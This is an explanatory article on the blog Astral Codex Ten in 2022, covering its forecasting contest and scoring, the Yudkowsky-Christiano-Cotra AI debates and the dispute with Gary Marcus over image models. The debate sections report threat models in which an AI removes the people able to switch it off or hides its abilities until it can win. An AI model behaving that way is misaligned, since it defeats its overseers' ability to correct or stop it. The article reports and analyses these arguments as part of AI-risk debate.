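# Astral Codex Ten in 2022: AI debates, a forecasting contest and the FTX collapse

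## The blog at the start of 2022 and its forecasting contest

Astral Codex Ten (ACX) is the blog of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. It began in January 2021 on the newsletter platform Substack, succeeding his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, and covers subjects including psychiatry, statistics, politics and AI. A year later it topped Substack's science category. In *Predictions For 2022* (2022), Alexander gave an 80% chance that the blog would be making more than $400,000 and a 40% chance that his medical practice would have at least 150 patients.

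Many of the blog's readers belong to the rationalist community, the effective altruism (EA) movement, or both. The rationalist community is a loose network of people who read and write on the forum LessWrong and related blogs. They are interested in sound reasoning and have long worried about risks from AI. EA tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. Its members support causes from malaria nets to animal welfare, and many think preventing an AI catastrophe is the top priority. AI researchers also read the blog.

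Arguments about AI in these circles use a few technical terms. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest models at the start of 2022 had hundreds of billions of them. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, keep gaining abilities as their size, data and computing power grow, without a fundamentally new design. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend.

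Most of the AI forecasts Alexander discussed in 2022 would take years or decades to check. His forecasting contest mostly covered ordinary news and could be scored within a year, so it gives some measure of how well this crowd forecasts.

### A list that readers could answer

Every winter Alexander published probabilities for the year ahead, and a year later he graded them for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen. Sam Marks, a mathematics graduate student at Harvard, came up with the contest and ran it with Eric Neyman, a graduate student at Columbia working on ways to elicit and combine forecasts. Marks pointed out in the contest description that forecasts can be well calibrated without being informative. Someone who picks a team at random for every basketball game and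 gives it a 50% chance of winning will end the season with near-perfect calibration.

Others had already begun to answer Alexander's list with their own numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and former trader, went through it every year and said whether he would buy, sell or hold at Alexander's probability, as he explains in *Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions*. The LessWrong user SimonM then scored both men against prediction markets, sites where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price works as a probability. In his 2022 post, Alexander gave his own buy, sell or hold judgments on two lists by journalists, one from Vox's Future Perfect section and one by the columnist Matthew Yglesias. Marks and Neyman drew 74 public questions from this material and put them in a form, and the results cover 71 of them.

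Entrants could see Alexander's probability next to each event, along with the Vox or Yglesias number where one existed, and a blank answer counted as Alexander's. One Astral Codex Ten reader objected that a beginner might as well copy the list, and asked to see the questions before the predictions next time. The rules, which relied on trust, barred entrants from looking at prediction markets or spending more than five minutes on a question. The winner would get a free subscription and "eternal glory". The form closed on 14 February 2022, ten days before Russia invaded Ukraine.

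### Log loss

The contest description promised only "a scoring rule", meaning a formula that turns a stated probability and the outcome into a score. When Astral Codex Ten (2023) published the results the following January, Alexander named the rule: log loss. On each question the entrant loses

−ln(*p*),

where *p* is the probability that the entrant gave to whatever happened. The losses add up, and the lowest total wins.

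An entrant who gave the invasion of Ukraine a 40% chance received a penalty of −ln(0.4) = 0.92, and one who gave it a 90% chance received 0.11. If Russia had not invaded, the penalty would have been 0.51 for the 40% forecast and 2.30 for the 90% forecast. A 50% forecast receives a penalty of 0.69 either way.

The 40% was Alexander's own forecast, because he had kept Yglesias's 60% for no invasion. In a post from the first days of the war, Astral Codex Ten (2022), he graded himself "medium". He also admitted that he had given a major flare-up 50% elsewhere on the same list and had forgotten that number by the time he reached the invasion. He said Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public, stood at 44% when he posted his forecasts at the end of January. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* gives 52% for 18 January and 65% for 12 February, which is hard to reconcile with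 his figure unless the numbers come from different questions.

On average, log loss rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a loss of 0.61 if they forecast 70% and 0.76 if they forecast 90%. But log loss heavily penalizes wrong forecasts near 0% or 100%, and a forecast of 0% for something that then happens incurs an infinite loss. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, the mathematician Niall MacKay (2025) likens this to a gambler who stakes the whole bank on the wrong outcome and can no longer play.

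### Who did well in 2022

An entry of 50% on everything scored 40.21, and 11% of the 508 entrants did worse. That score covers the 61 questions for which the organisers had market prices. At 0.693 per question, the total should be 42.3, and Alexander does not explain the gap; 58 questions would give almost exactly 40.21. Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, won with 25.68. Alexander was slightly above the median, at the 54th percentile, and noted that everyone else had the advantage of seeing his answers. On the questions taken from their own lists, Yglesias scored at the 46th percentile and the Vox team at the 17th. Alexander had not double-checked that calculation, and both had published their numbers some weeks before the others.

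An average of all 508 forecasts would have placed at the 84th percentile. Twelve "superforecasters", whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his team had identified as consistently good forecasters, also took part. The median superforecaster also placed at the 84th percentile, and the average of the twelve superforecasters' forecasts placed at the 97th.

The crowd did well partly because of arithmetic. As MacKay explains, the shape of the scoring formula ensures that an average forecast scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average. If one person gives the invasion a 40% chance and another gives it 90%, their average forecast of 65% loses 0.43, while the two people lose 0.51 on average. The crowd's average also beat five entrants out of six, which the arithmetic does not guarantee.

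Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) describes a more sophisticated method that Marks and Neyman also tried. They converted the probabilities to odds, took the geometric mean, and then "extremized" the result by moving it further from Alexander's forecast, which stood in for what everybody knew at the outset. Plain averaging counts that shared knowledge repeatedly, which dilutes what each forecaster knows privately. For example, forecasts of 40% and 90% correspond to odds of 2:3 and 9:1, whose geometric mean is about 2.45:1, or 71%. If Alexander's forecast is 40%, multiplying the distance from it (in log odds) by 1.55, the factor that had worked best on Metaculus data, gives 83%. The organisers stretched the distance less where entrants agreed with each other.

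On some questions this made a large difference. A reader noticed in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that Alexander had given inflation below 3% an 80% chance, while the plain average was 51% and the adjusted aggregate 35%. Inflation ended up far above 3%. But over the whole contest, the adjusted aggregate reached only the 85th percentile, one point above plain averaging. This is weak evidence against the method. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman's doctoral thesis, cites several earlier experiments in which extremizing helped, and Neyman had warned in March that with so few questions, luck would largely decide which method looked best.

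The prediction markets scored higher than all of these, at the 99.5th percentile. In March Alexander had nearly dismissed them, because most of the prices came from Manifold, a play-money site that had barely launched, and were based on one or two bets. In January he attributed their success to traders having no five-minute limit. Marks and Neyman thought it more likely that people bet only where they know something, whereas most entrants answered every question.

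Almost no personal traits correlated with accuracy. Liberals did better than conservatives on raw scores, and older entrants did better than younger ones. But a few very bad entries can distort raw scores, and both differences disappeared when Neyman compared percentile ranks. LessWrong users did no better than other entrants, which disappointed Alexander. The possible exception was the 14 entrants who reported an IQ above 150, who did almost as well as the superforecasters. A reply under *ACX 2022 Prediction Contest Results* (2023), the LessWrong copy of the post, gives a p-value of 0.0002, which assumes that the cutoff of 150 was chosen in advance. Another reader asked for the figures at 130, 140 and 160, a reasonable request because Alexander says the result was sensitive to the cutoff.

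### Luck and linked questions

Kupyn's own account suggests that luck may have played a large part in his win. He was trying to finish first rather than to get each probability right, and he considered last place no worse than second, so he looked for outcomes that few other entrants would predict. He thought that people were underestimating the chance of an invasion of Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. He therefore made his forecasts on all of these more extreme than he would have if he had considered each alone. He thinks he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

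A single prize makes it sensible for forecasters to exaggerate their confidence, which undoes the scoring rule's reward for honesty. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) reviews earlier work showing that forecasters who care about their rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, wrote on his entry form that he was "just being overconfident" because Alexander had promised glory to the winner.

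The 71 questions also carry less information than their number suggests, because some of them were linked. Alexander missed three that largely reflect a single mistake about the economy. He gave a 90% chance that inflation would be below 5%, an 80% chance that it would be below 3%, and a 90% chance that the Dow Jones index would be above 35,000. US inflation for the year came to about 6.5% and the Dow ended near 33,000. He lost 6.2 points on those three answers, where 50% on each would have lost him 2.1, and anyone who had left them blank took the same loss.

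Chance matters a great deal in forecasting contests, even when questions are independent and everyone is honest. The statistician David Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 entrants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often somewhere around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the very best never won. The best entrants give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same score, while among the many middling entrants, someone's errors happen to shift their forecasts toward the actual outcomes. When Aldous made all the entrants less accurate, skill mattered more, but winners still came from outside the top few more often than one would guess.

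The ACX contest had more entrants and fewer questions, which should make luck matter even more. But Aldous assumed that his entrants' errors were independent, and the errors of people looking at the same list of Alexander's numbers surely were not. Small changes in grading were enough to change the order of the leaders. After a participant found flaws in how the organisers had resolved some questions, third, fourth and fifth place each went to a different entrant, and Alexander gave prizes under both the original and the revised grading.

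The percentiles also compare only people who volunteered to fill in a long form on a blog that covers forecasting, so the 84th percentile of that group is not the same as the 84th percentile of the public or of professional analysts. The null result for LessWrong users means only that they did no better than other ACX readers, many of whom think about forecasting in much the same way.

### The contest after 2022

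The 2023 contest had 50 new questions, including one about Alexander's June 2022 bet about image-generating AI. Astral Codex Ten's *2023 Prediction Contest* described two ways to enter. Blind Mode kept the old limits on research and hid other people's answers, including Alexander's. Full Mode allowed any method, including studying the 3,295 blind entries, which the blog's *Stage 2 Of Prediction Contest* made available to entrants. The table compares the results, from the blog's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), with those of the year before.

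| Forecast | Percentile, 2022 | Percentile, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 54th | 88th |
| Median superforecaster | 84th (12 people) | 70th (56 people) |
| Average of all entrants | 84th | 95th |
| Average of the superforecasters | 97th | above the 95th |
| Prediction markets | 99.5th (mostly Manifold) | 89th (Manifold) |
| Metaculus | no entry | 99.5th |

In the 2023 contest, the crowd average again did well, and averaging superforecasters again did better. The markets did not repeat their 2022 success. Manifold now had around 150 traders on a typical question, but its prices did worse than the median of 150 randomly chosen entrants. Metaculus, which gives more weight to forecasters with a good record, scored best among the aggregates. All these comparisons call for some caution because the questions and the entrants both changed. Answering 50% to every question beat only 11% of entrants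 in 2022 but did about as well as the average entry in 2023. MacKay argues that scores from tournaments on different events can't be compared fairly.

Forecasters' traits again explained little of their accuracy. When readers analysed the 2023 data in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, the strongest correlation between a survey answer and accuracy was below 0.22. A reader had complained, under the blog's post launching the contest, that many questions favoured people who follow SpaceX, OpenAI and stablecoins, so a good score might reflect reading habits more than general forecasting skill.

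The second year gives better evidence about luck and skill than the first. Five of the 15 top scorers from 2022 entered again, and on average they reached the 88th percentile. If their earlier success had been pure luck, they would have averaged about the 50th, give or take 13 points. So the skill was real, but the 88th percentile of that field means roughly 395th place. Alexander concluded that most winners have about 90th-percentile skill and owe the rest of their success to luck. Five volunteers are a small sample, and the records of regular forecasters are mixed. Peter Wildeford, of the EA organisation Rethink Priorities, came 20th in 2022, then 65th in Blind Mode and 12th in Full Mode. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* reports that the blogger finished 2nd of 838 in a tournament in the last quarter of 2023, and 552nd of 709 in the next quarter's.

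Metaculus has hosted the contest since 2024. Wildeford won the 2025 edition against 2,974 other entrants, and the best AI entrant came ninth, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026). The 2026 edition, which offers $10,000 in prizes and allows bots, is still running. By the middle of that year, Alexander judged the best bots and the best human forecasters too close to tell apart in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

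## Alexander's reviews of Yudkowsky's debates, from January 2022

Four weeks before the contest closed, Alexander began a series of posts about when AI will overtake people, how suddenly, and whether anyone will survive. The posts review debates between Eliezer Yudkowsky and other people who work on AI risk. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and had been warning about AI since the early 2000s. In late 2021 he and his colleagues published a set of these debates, many of which took place on the chat platform Discord.

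### Yudkowsky's pessimism

By this time AI safety had become a respectable field. OpenAI and DeepMind had safety teams, donors were generous, and most researchers reported slow but encouraging progress. Yudkowsky thought all their solutions would fail. According to *Practically-a-book review* (Alexander, 2022), Yudkowsky compared himself to someone arguing with inventors of perpetual motion machines, who respond to each refutation by adding another pulley.

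His case starts from how developers train AI, which is by rewarding a system for good results without knowing what goals it picks up. Evolution favoured people who had many children, but people came to want sex, and contraception let them have sex without having children. An AI trained to win at chess might likewise end up pursuing something that merely went along with winning. While the system is weak, playing good chess is the best way to get what it wants. A much stronger system might do better by first removing the people who could switch it off.

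Yudkowsky also thought that one careful developer would not be enough. In these debates, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do the full range of things people can. In the best case, he expected a few groups to have AGI for three months to two years before too many others could build it, and any one of those others could destroy the world. So one of the first groups would have to use its AI to stop everyone else. To show how drastic the act would have to be, he gave the example of self-replicating nanomachines that melt all GPUs, the chips AI depends on. He thought it would be extremely hard to build an AI that could do this safely.

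### Richard Ngo and tool AI

Richard Ngo, of OpenAI's Futures team, granted most of this for the sake of argument and asked whether a tool AI could avoid the problem. A tool AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or driving a car, while an agent AI makes plans to achieve goals in the world. If a tool could design the nanomachines, nobody would need to build an agent. The history of chess programs gave Ngo some support. In 1979 the writer Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat the best chess players would also be intelligent enough to give up chess for philosophy. Chess engines passed that level long ago and still only play chess.

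Yudkowsky replied that the tools of 2021 mostly store shallow patterns. He thought a task this new requires a system that searches through possible actions for ones that work.

Ngo then suggested a planner that never acts. People would describe a situation and a goal, and the planner would output a plan, whether the situation came from real life or from a Harry Potter book. Yudkowsky thought this would be slightly safer at best. People would still have to carry out the plan, and it would probably be far beyond their understanding, since they would already have thought of any safe and easy one. If engineers built nanomachines from a design they couldn't check, they would be letting the AI act on the world. Limiting the planner to hypothetical problems would hardly help, because anyone could describe the real world to it as a hypothetical. Yudkowsky thought the danger came from the planning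 itself. Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated, noted that some listeners would still see a difference between describing plans and executing them. Yudkowsky agreed that there was one, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from something dangerous.

Alexander applied the idea to an imaginary, infinitely good version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If someone prompted it with the opening of a paper that solves alignment, it would write the rest. But it would also correctly describe what a malevolent superintelligence would do next, if asked. It must therefore contain an accurate model of such an agent, and the only missing part is a connection from that model to something that can act.

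The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had convinced Alexander with an earlier version of the tool argument, but Yudkowsky's reply changed his mind. Alexander now believed that a planner could become an agent by accident, because training strengthens whatever earns more reward. But he could not tell whether the chance was 50% or 99%. When he asked, Yudkowsky answered that a plan that seems 99% likely to work, even to a very good pessimist, has perhaps a 50% chance in real life.

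The conversation gave good reasons to think that planners and agents are closely related, but much less reason to think that training alone would turn a planner into an agent. AI companies now deliberately build and sell agents that consist largely of a language model and a program that carries out the steps the model writes.

### Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors

The second review, *Biological Anchors*, came out on 23 February 2022 and dealt with AI forecasting. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the large EA foundation Open Philanthropy, had written a 169-page report on when to expect "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method compares the computing power needed to train such an AI with quantities taken from biology.

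Cotra started from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. She assumed an AI would need ten times as many, because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. A Japanese supercomputer could already run a program of that size in 2022, but training a program takes far more computing than running it. To estimate how much more, Cotra used six anchors. Three of them assume a neural network that does as much computing as the brain. They differ in the network's "horizon", the time it takes to learn whether an action succeeded.

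| Anchor | Operations needed for training | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| All the computing a brain does while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| All the computing done by animals during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| A network with as many parameters as the genome | 10³³ | 10% |

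At 2020 prices, 10³³ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make this affordable. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. In her model, transformative AI arrives when that spending covers the cost of training it. Combining the anchors, Cotra got a 10% chance of this by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

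In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) called this approach "the trick that never works". In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used a similar method to predict human-level AI by 2010. Moravec was almost exactly right about the growth of computing power, but the AI did not arrive. Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computing power is no more relevant to AGI than its power consumption, since nobody expects AGI as soon as computers can draw the brain's 20 watts.

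He also denied that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could substitute for new ideas. He reckoned that Cotra's rate implied researchers using 2006 methods could match any 2021 AI with about fifty times the computing power, which seemed absurd to him. He expected new ideas to bring AGI well before 2050, although he declined to give a probability distribution. He also pointed to Platt's law, a joke that every forecast puts AI thirty years away, which is close to Cotra's median of 32 years.

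Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that computing power was a much better yardstick than watts, because AI systematically improved with more of it and seemed to reach insect-like abilities at roughly insect-like levels of computing. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both camps, added that new methods tend to appear once researchers have enough computing power to experiment with. Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with the report, pointed to chess. Modern software would have let a team win the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000. But he conceded that software mattered more for reaching the 2015 level of play, which the old programs could not reach on any realistic amount of hardware.

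Shulman's argument impressed Alexander, who concluded that he would "not make an update of literally zero" after reading Cotra's report. Her forecast dates were close to what he already believed from Metaculus and a survey of experts. He saw no way to adopt Yudkowsky's view without numbers, and compared it to a black box with "EARLY" scrawled on it.

Alexander had also tested how much the forecast depended on Cotra's assumptions. He changed several at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. One of his changes sped up algorithmic progress, but others slowed the growth of budgets and the fall in hardware prices, so the test could not isolate the effect of algorithmic progress.

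In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Alexander reports that Cotra had expected effective computing power, meaning raw computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, but algorithms improved threefold each year instead of by the 30% or so she had expected. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the rate she forecast and less than 12 at the actual rate. When the analyst John Crox put the new figures into a later version of the model, it gave 2030 as the date of AGI.

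Cotra had based her rate mainly on one study of image recognition, an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings. She then adjusted the rate downward. She said she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of the model.

Alexander's verdict on Yudkowsky is mixed. The revolution in methods that Yudkowsky seemed to predict hadn't happened by early 2026, and progress had mostly stayed smooth and measurable. But Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was basically right that AGI would come before the 2050s either way, because people would find better methods if the existing ones were too slow. Yudkowsky himself considers the whole critique clearly correct in retrospect, which is hard to reconcile with how well the model does once a single rate is corrected.

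### Paul Christiano and the speed of takeoff

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, published on 4 April 2022, Alexander reviewed a debate about takeoff, the transition from AI with a modest economic effect to AI that transforms the world. Yudkowsky had argued since a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson that takeoff would last between hours and a few years. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who ran an alignment nonprofit, had become the main defender of a gradual takeoff, though he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

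Christiano made a testable prediction that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At the time, output was doubling about every 25 years, or growing by just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, which everyone would notice. He reasoned that people can usually build a slightly worse version of an invention slightly earlier, and that a slightly worse version of something transformative is still very valuable.

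A slow takeoff would leave time to test AI systems that are not yet dangerous and to involve governments, but no single group would control what happened. In a fast takeoff, researchers would have to solve alignment in advance, without trial and error, and whoever built the first dangerous AI might decide everything.

Yudkowsky had two objections that apply even if the technology improves smoothly. He argued that regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years, but can't delay an AI that destroys the world without their approval. An AI might also hide its abilities until it is strong enough to win. In both cases, economic output would look normal until the AI acted. So if Christiano's criterion isn't met, that alone would not show that AI research moved in jumps.

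But Yudkowsky also expected jumps in the technology itself. His favourite example was the step from chimpanzees to humans. Neuron counts roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with unremarkable results, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, who built nuclear weapons and spaceships. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Yudkowsky thought most such increases might bring modest gains until one produced an AI that could conquer the world. He also thought the first transformative AI might depend on a new insight, much as the Wright brothers succeeded by building a plane that could fly rather than a larger version of one that couldn't.

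Christiano admitted that the example was awkward for him. He answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so large improvements in those abilities were available but unused. AI companies, by contrast, look hard for anything that makes their products more useful. Alexander compares evolution to a firm that makes excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it set one up, but few firms would make that mistake.

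Yudkowsky agreed that progress would look different when developers aim for general ability, but saw no reason to conclude that it would be smooth. Alexander decided that the chimpanzee example should not carry much weight, and complained that Yudkowsky kept returning to it while saying that people should reason about AI directly instead of by analogy.

### Self-improvement

Yudkowsky's direct argument was that AI could improve itself, since an AI better than people at AI research could build a still better one, and so on. Christiano answered that an AI mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it, so progress will speed up without a sudden jump.

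Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops do not behave this way, and that there is a huge difference between a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. In a nuclear reactor, the factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If a million fissions start the process, the ten-thousandth generation after them has about 45 fissions at a factor of 0.999 and about 22 billion at 1.001.

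The comparison confused Alexander, because improvements to an AI do not die out as neutrons do. Any AI that can keep improving itself is past the threshold, and the important variable is how long each improvement takes. He imagined an immortal Elon Musk who can edit his own brain and needs a year for his first breakthrough. The second might take longer because he has already made the easiest one, or it might take less time because he is now slightly more intelligent.

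If the first breakthrough takes a year and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, an unlimited number of them fit into ten years. If each takes 10% longer, the first ten take 16 years. So Yudkowsky is right that small differences can lead to very different outcomes. But if each breakthrough takes only 0.1% less time than the last, the explosion is a thousand years away. Reactors can run away quickly because a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how long a generation of AI research would last. Yudkowsky suggested that the mediocre self-improver might come only a month before the great one, while Christiano expected years.

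On this point Alexander sided with Christiano. Programmers were already using Codex, OpenAI's coding model, which probably made AI research a little easier, and better models could gradually take over more of the work. Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff requires a landscape "full of gaps", in which an AI helps a little, further progress brings no benefit for a long stretch, and then superintelligence suddenly arrives. Alexander saw no particular evidence for such gaps. Yudkowsky thought people who argue this way unfairly treat smooth progress as the default and ask only the other side for evidence.

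Yudkowsky's side has a better reply in an exchange that Alexander quotes from the comments on the debate. One commenter pointed out that successive GPT models had mostly followed the existing trend on a standard measure of how well a program predicts text. The blogger Gwern replied that nobody could have told from the trend at what score a model would become useful. A smooth trend is of little help if people don't know where on it dangerous abilities appear. Christiano offered to predict gradual change in any other measure Yudkowsky named, such as revenue or jobs, and was sceptical of a position whose holder couldn't name one.

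Alexander judged the result by the audience's views and called it "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". Metaculus gave Christiano's criterion a 69% chance, about 4 percentage points less than before the debate. In a survey by the LessWrong user Rafael Harth, where 1 meant strong agreement with Christiano and 9 strong agreement with Yudkowsky, the median moved from 5 to 7. Both results shifted toward Yudkowsky, but the Metaculus forecast still favored Christiano while the survey median favored Yudkowsky, so they are less similar than Alexander describes. The criterion is still unresolved because world output has not yet doubled in four years or in one.

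### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

When the two men talked directly, they spent most of the time looking for something to bet on. This was difficult because, as Alexander puts it, one expects steady growth and the other expects steady growth "until we suddenly die". They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the terms. They bet on whether an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win gold at it under the contest's time limits. Alexander wrote "before 2025", which leaves out the year that decided the bet. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem.

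Yudkowsky and Christiano were betting only for credit. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. One bit is a difference of 0.69 points under the ACX contest's log loss. If no AI won, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. About a week earlier, traders in the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had put the chance at 45%. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Neither model solved problem 6, the hardest, so his other prediction held.

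Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, but that he would change his mind less if the hardest problems remained unsolved. He had also warned that the bet provides little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automated proofs. Yudkowsky deserves credit for the better forecast, but a twofold difference in probability on one question is weak support for his view of takeoff.

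### Alexander's later views

Yudkowsky has not become more hopeful. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises the book as claiming that life on Earth will end if AI companies make AI that is smarter than people at everything. In his review that September, Alexander placed himself among the many people in AI safety who are uncertain and put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 5% to 30%. In March 2023 he had estimated it at about 33%.

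*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his retrospective on Cotra's forecast, is more critical of people who take comfort in uncertainty. Critics had said that such a speculative model could easily be wrong, and many of them concluded there was no need to worry. The model was wrong, but Alexander points out that it erred in the more dangerous direction.

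## The dispute with Gary Marcus and the image-model bet, from June 2022

Cotra's method assumes that AI keeps improving as computing power grows. In June 2022 Alexander defended that assumption against Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of neural networks, in an argument that began with AI-generated images.

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had announced that spring, draws a picture from a written description, or prompt. It was bad at compositionality, which means combining parts correctly. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube beside a yellow pyramid, most of the shapes and colours appeared, but often in the wrong combinations. One of his prompts for stained-glass window designs described a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth, and some of the results were half woman and half raven. He guessed that a slightly better language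 model would solve most of these problems, and expected that to take a few months.

Marcus thought the problem went much deeper. In *Horse rides astronaut* (2022), he argued that complex sentences easily fooled DALL-E 2. The title phrase contains the same words as "astronaut rides horse", so a program that ignores how the words fit together will tend to draw the more familiar scene for both.

### Marcus's old prompts

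In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander based his argument on the track record of language models. In January 2020, Marcus had published a list of easy questions that GPT-2 failed. For example, given a story about adding one trophy to two others, GPT-2 gave the total as five. Alexander tried nine of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he graded. He also tried similar questions of his own, in case OpenAI had patched the model's answers to the published ones.

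Alexander then gave the newer version six prompts that the first GPT-3 had failed. In one, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. The first GPT-3 had continued the story with the person drinking it and dying, while the newer version had the person take a sip to see whether the grape juice had ruined the taste. Alexander scored the newer version 4.5 out of six. The half point was for a story about a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court, because the story at least treated this as inappropriate.

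Alexander saw a cycle in which Marcus finds a task that supposedly requires true intelligence, a bigger model does it a year or two later, and the critics move on to a slightly harder task. But he stressed that the pattern did not prove Marcus wrong, because programmers could have fixed the faults of ELIZA, a primitive chatbot from the 1960s, one at a time without giving it anything like human intelligence.

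Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022). He agreed that the newer models did better on many of the old prompts, but said the question was whether "the general phenomena" could be reproduced. He thought GPT-3's successors were still unreliable at physical, social and practical reasoning, and that new failures would be easy to find. He also complained that OpenAI had never given him and his collaborator, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, proper access. They had tested about 150 prompts on GPT-3 and 14 on DALL-E 2 through other people's accounts.

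Davis pointed out that Alexander had tested only prompts that the older models got wrong, so his test could show improvement but not backsliding. GPT-3's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so even the old model might have got some of the six right on a second try. When Davis ran the full set of questions from 2020, he found a much smaller improvement, with fewer absurd answers but some new mistakes. These problems seriously weaken the score of 4.5 out of six as evidence. They matter less for the longer comparison, since Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2.

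### World-models and the forecasts for 2030

Marcus thought that language models lacked a model of the world, and that more text would only make them better at imitating people who have one. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

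In a second post that June, Alexander questioned whether people have world-models in Marcus's sense. He put the questions to a five-year-old, who got only 73% right, against GPT-3's 63%, even though five-year-olds have every part of the brain that adults have. He also cited the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man answered that he had only seen black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen.

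Alexander concluded that people build abstract reasoning out of cruder pattern-matching, with the help of age, concentration and culture, and that a neural network might do the same as it grows. He pointed out that when one part of the brain dies, another can often take over its work, which suggests much of the brain starts out as general-purpose material. He added that the few million years between chimpanzees and humans were enough time for the brain to get bigger, but probably not for a fundamentally new design to evolve.

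One child is a tiny sample, and a child and a language model can make the same number of mistakes for different reasons. But Alexander only needed to show that GPT-3's failures didn't rule out success at a larger scale, and on that he had the better argument. He gave his own theory of the brain a roughly 50% chance of being right. He also thought AI might become powerful or dangerous without thinking as people do. For example, an AI could conquer the world by imitating Caesar, whether or not it truly understood him.

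The post ends with five forecasts. Neurosymbolic systems, which Marcus favours, combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

| Alexander's forecast | Probability | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model appears that Marcus admits is significantly better than those of 2022 | 97% | True in substance |
| Before 2030, a language model makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might for example beat a 10-year-old | 66% | Looks likely |
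| AGI descends in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | On course |
| The same, with no paradigm shift to human-designed neurosymbolic systems | 66% | On course |
| The same, with no further paradigm shift of any kind | 40% | Arguable |

Language models have since won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, so the only doubt about the first forecast concerns its wording about Marcus's admission. The best models now easily handle written questions like the ones about trophies and grape juice, although a determined critic could still dispute whether they make "few or no embarrassing errors". The other three forecasts can't be settled until most people agree that AGI exists. Today's leading models descend from GPT-3, but developers now also train them to reason at length before answering, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is a paradigm shift.

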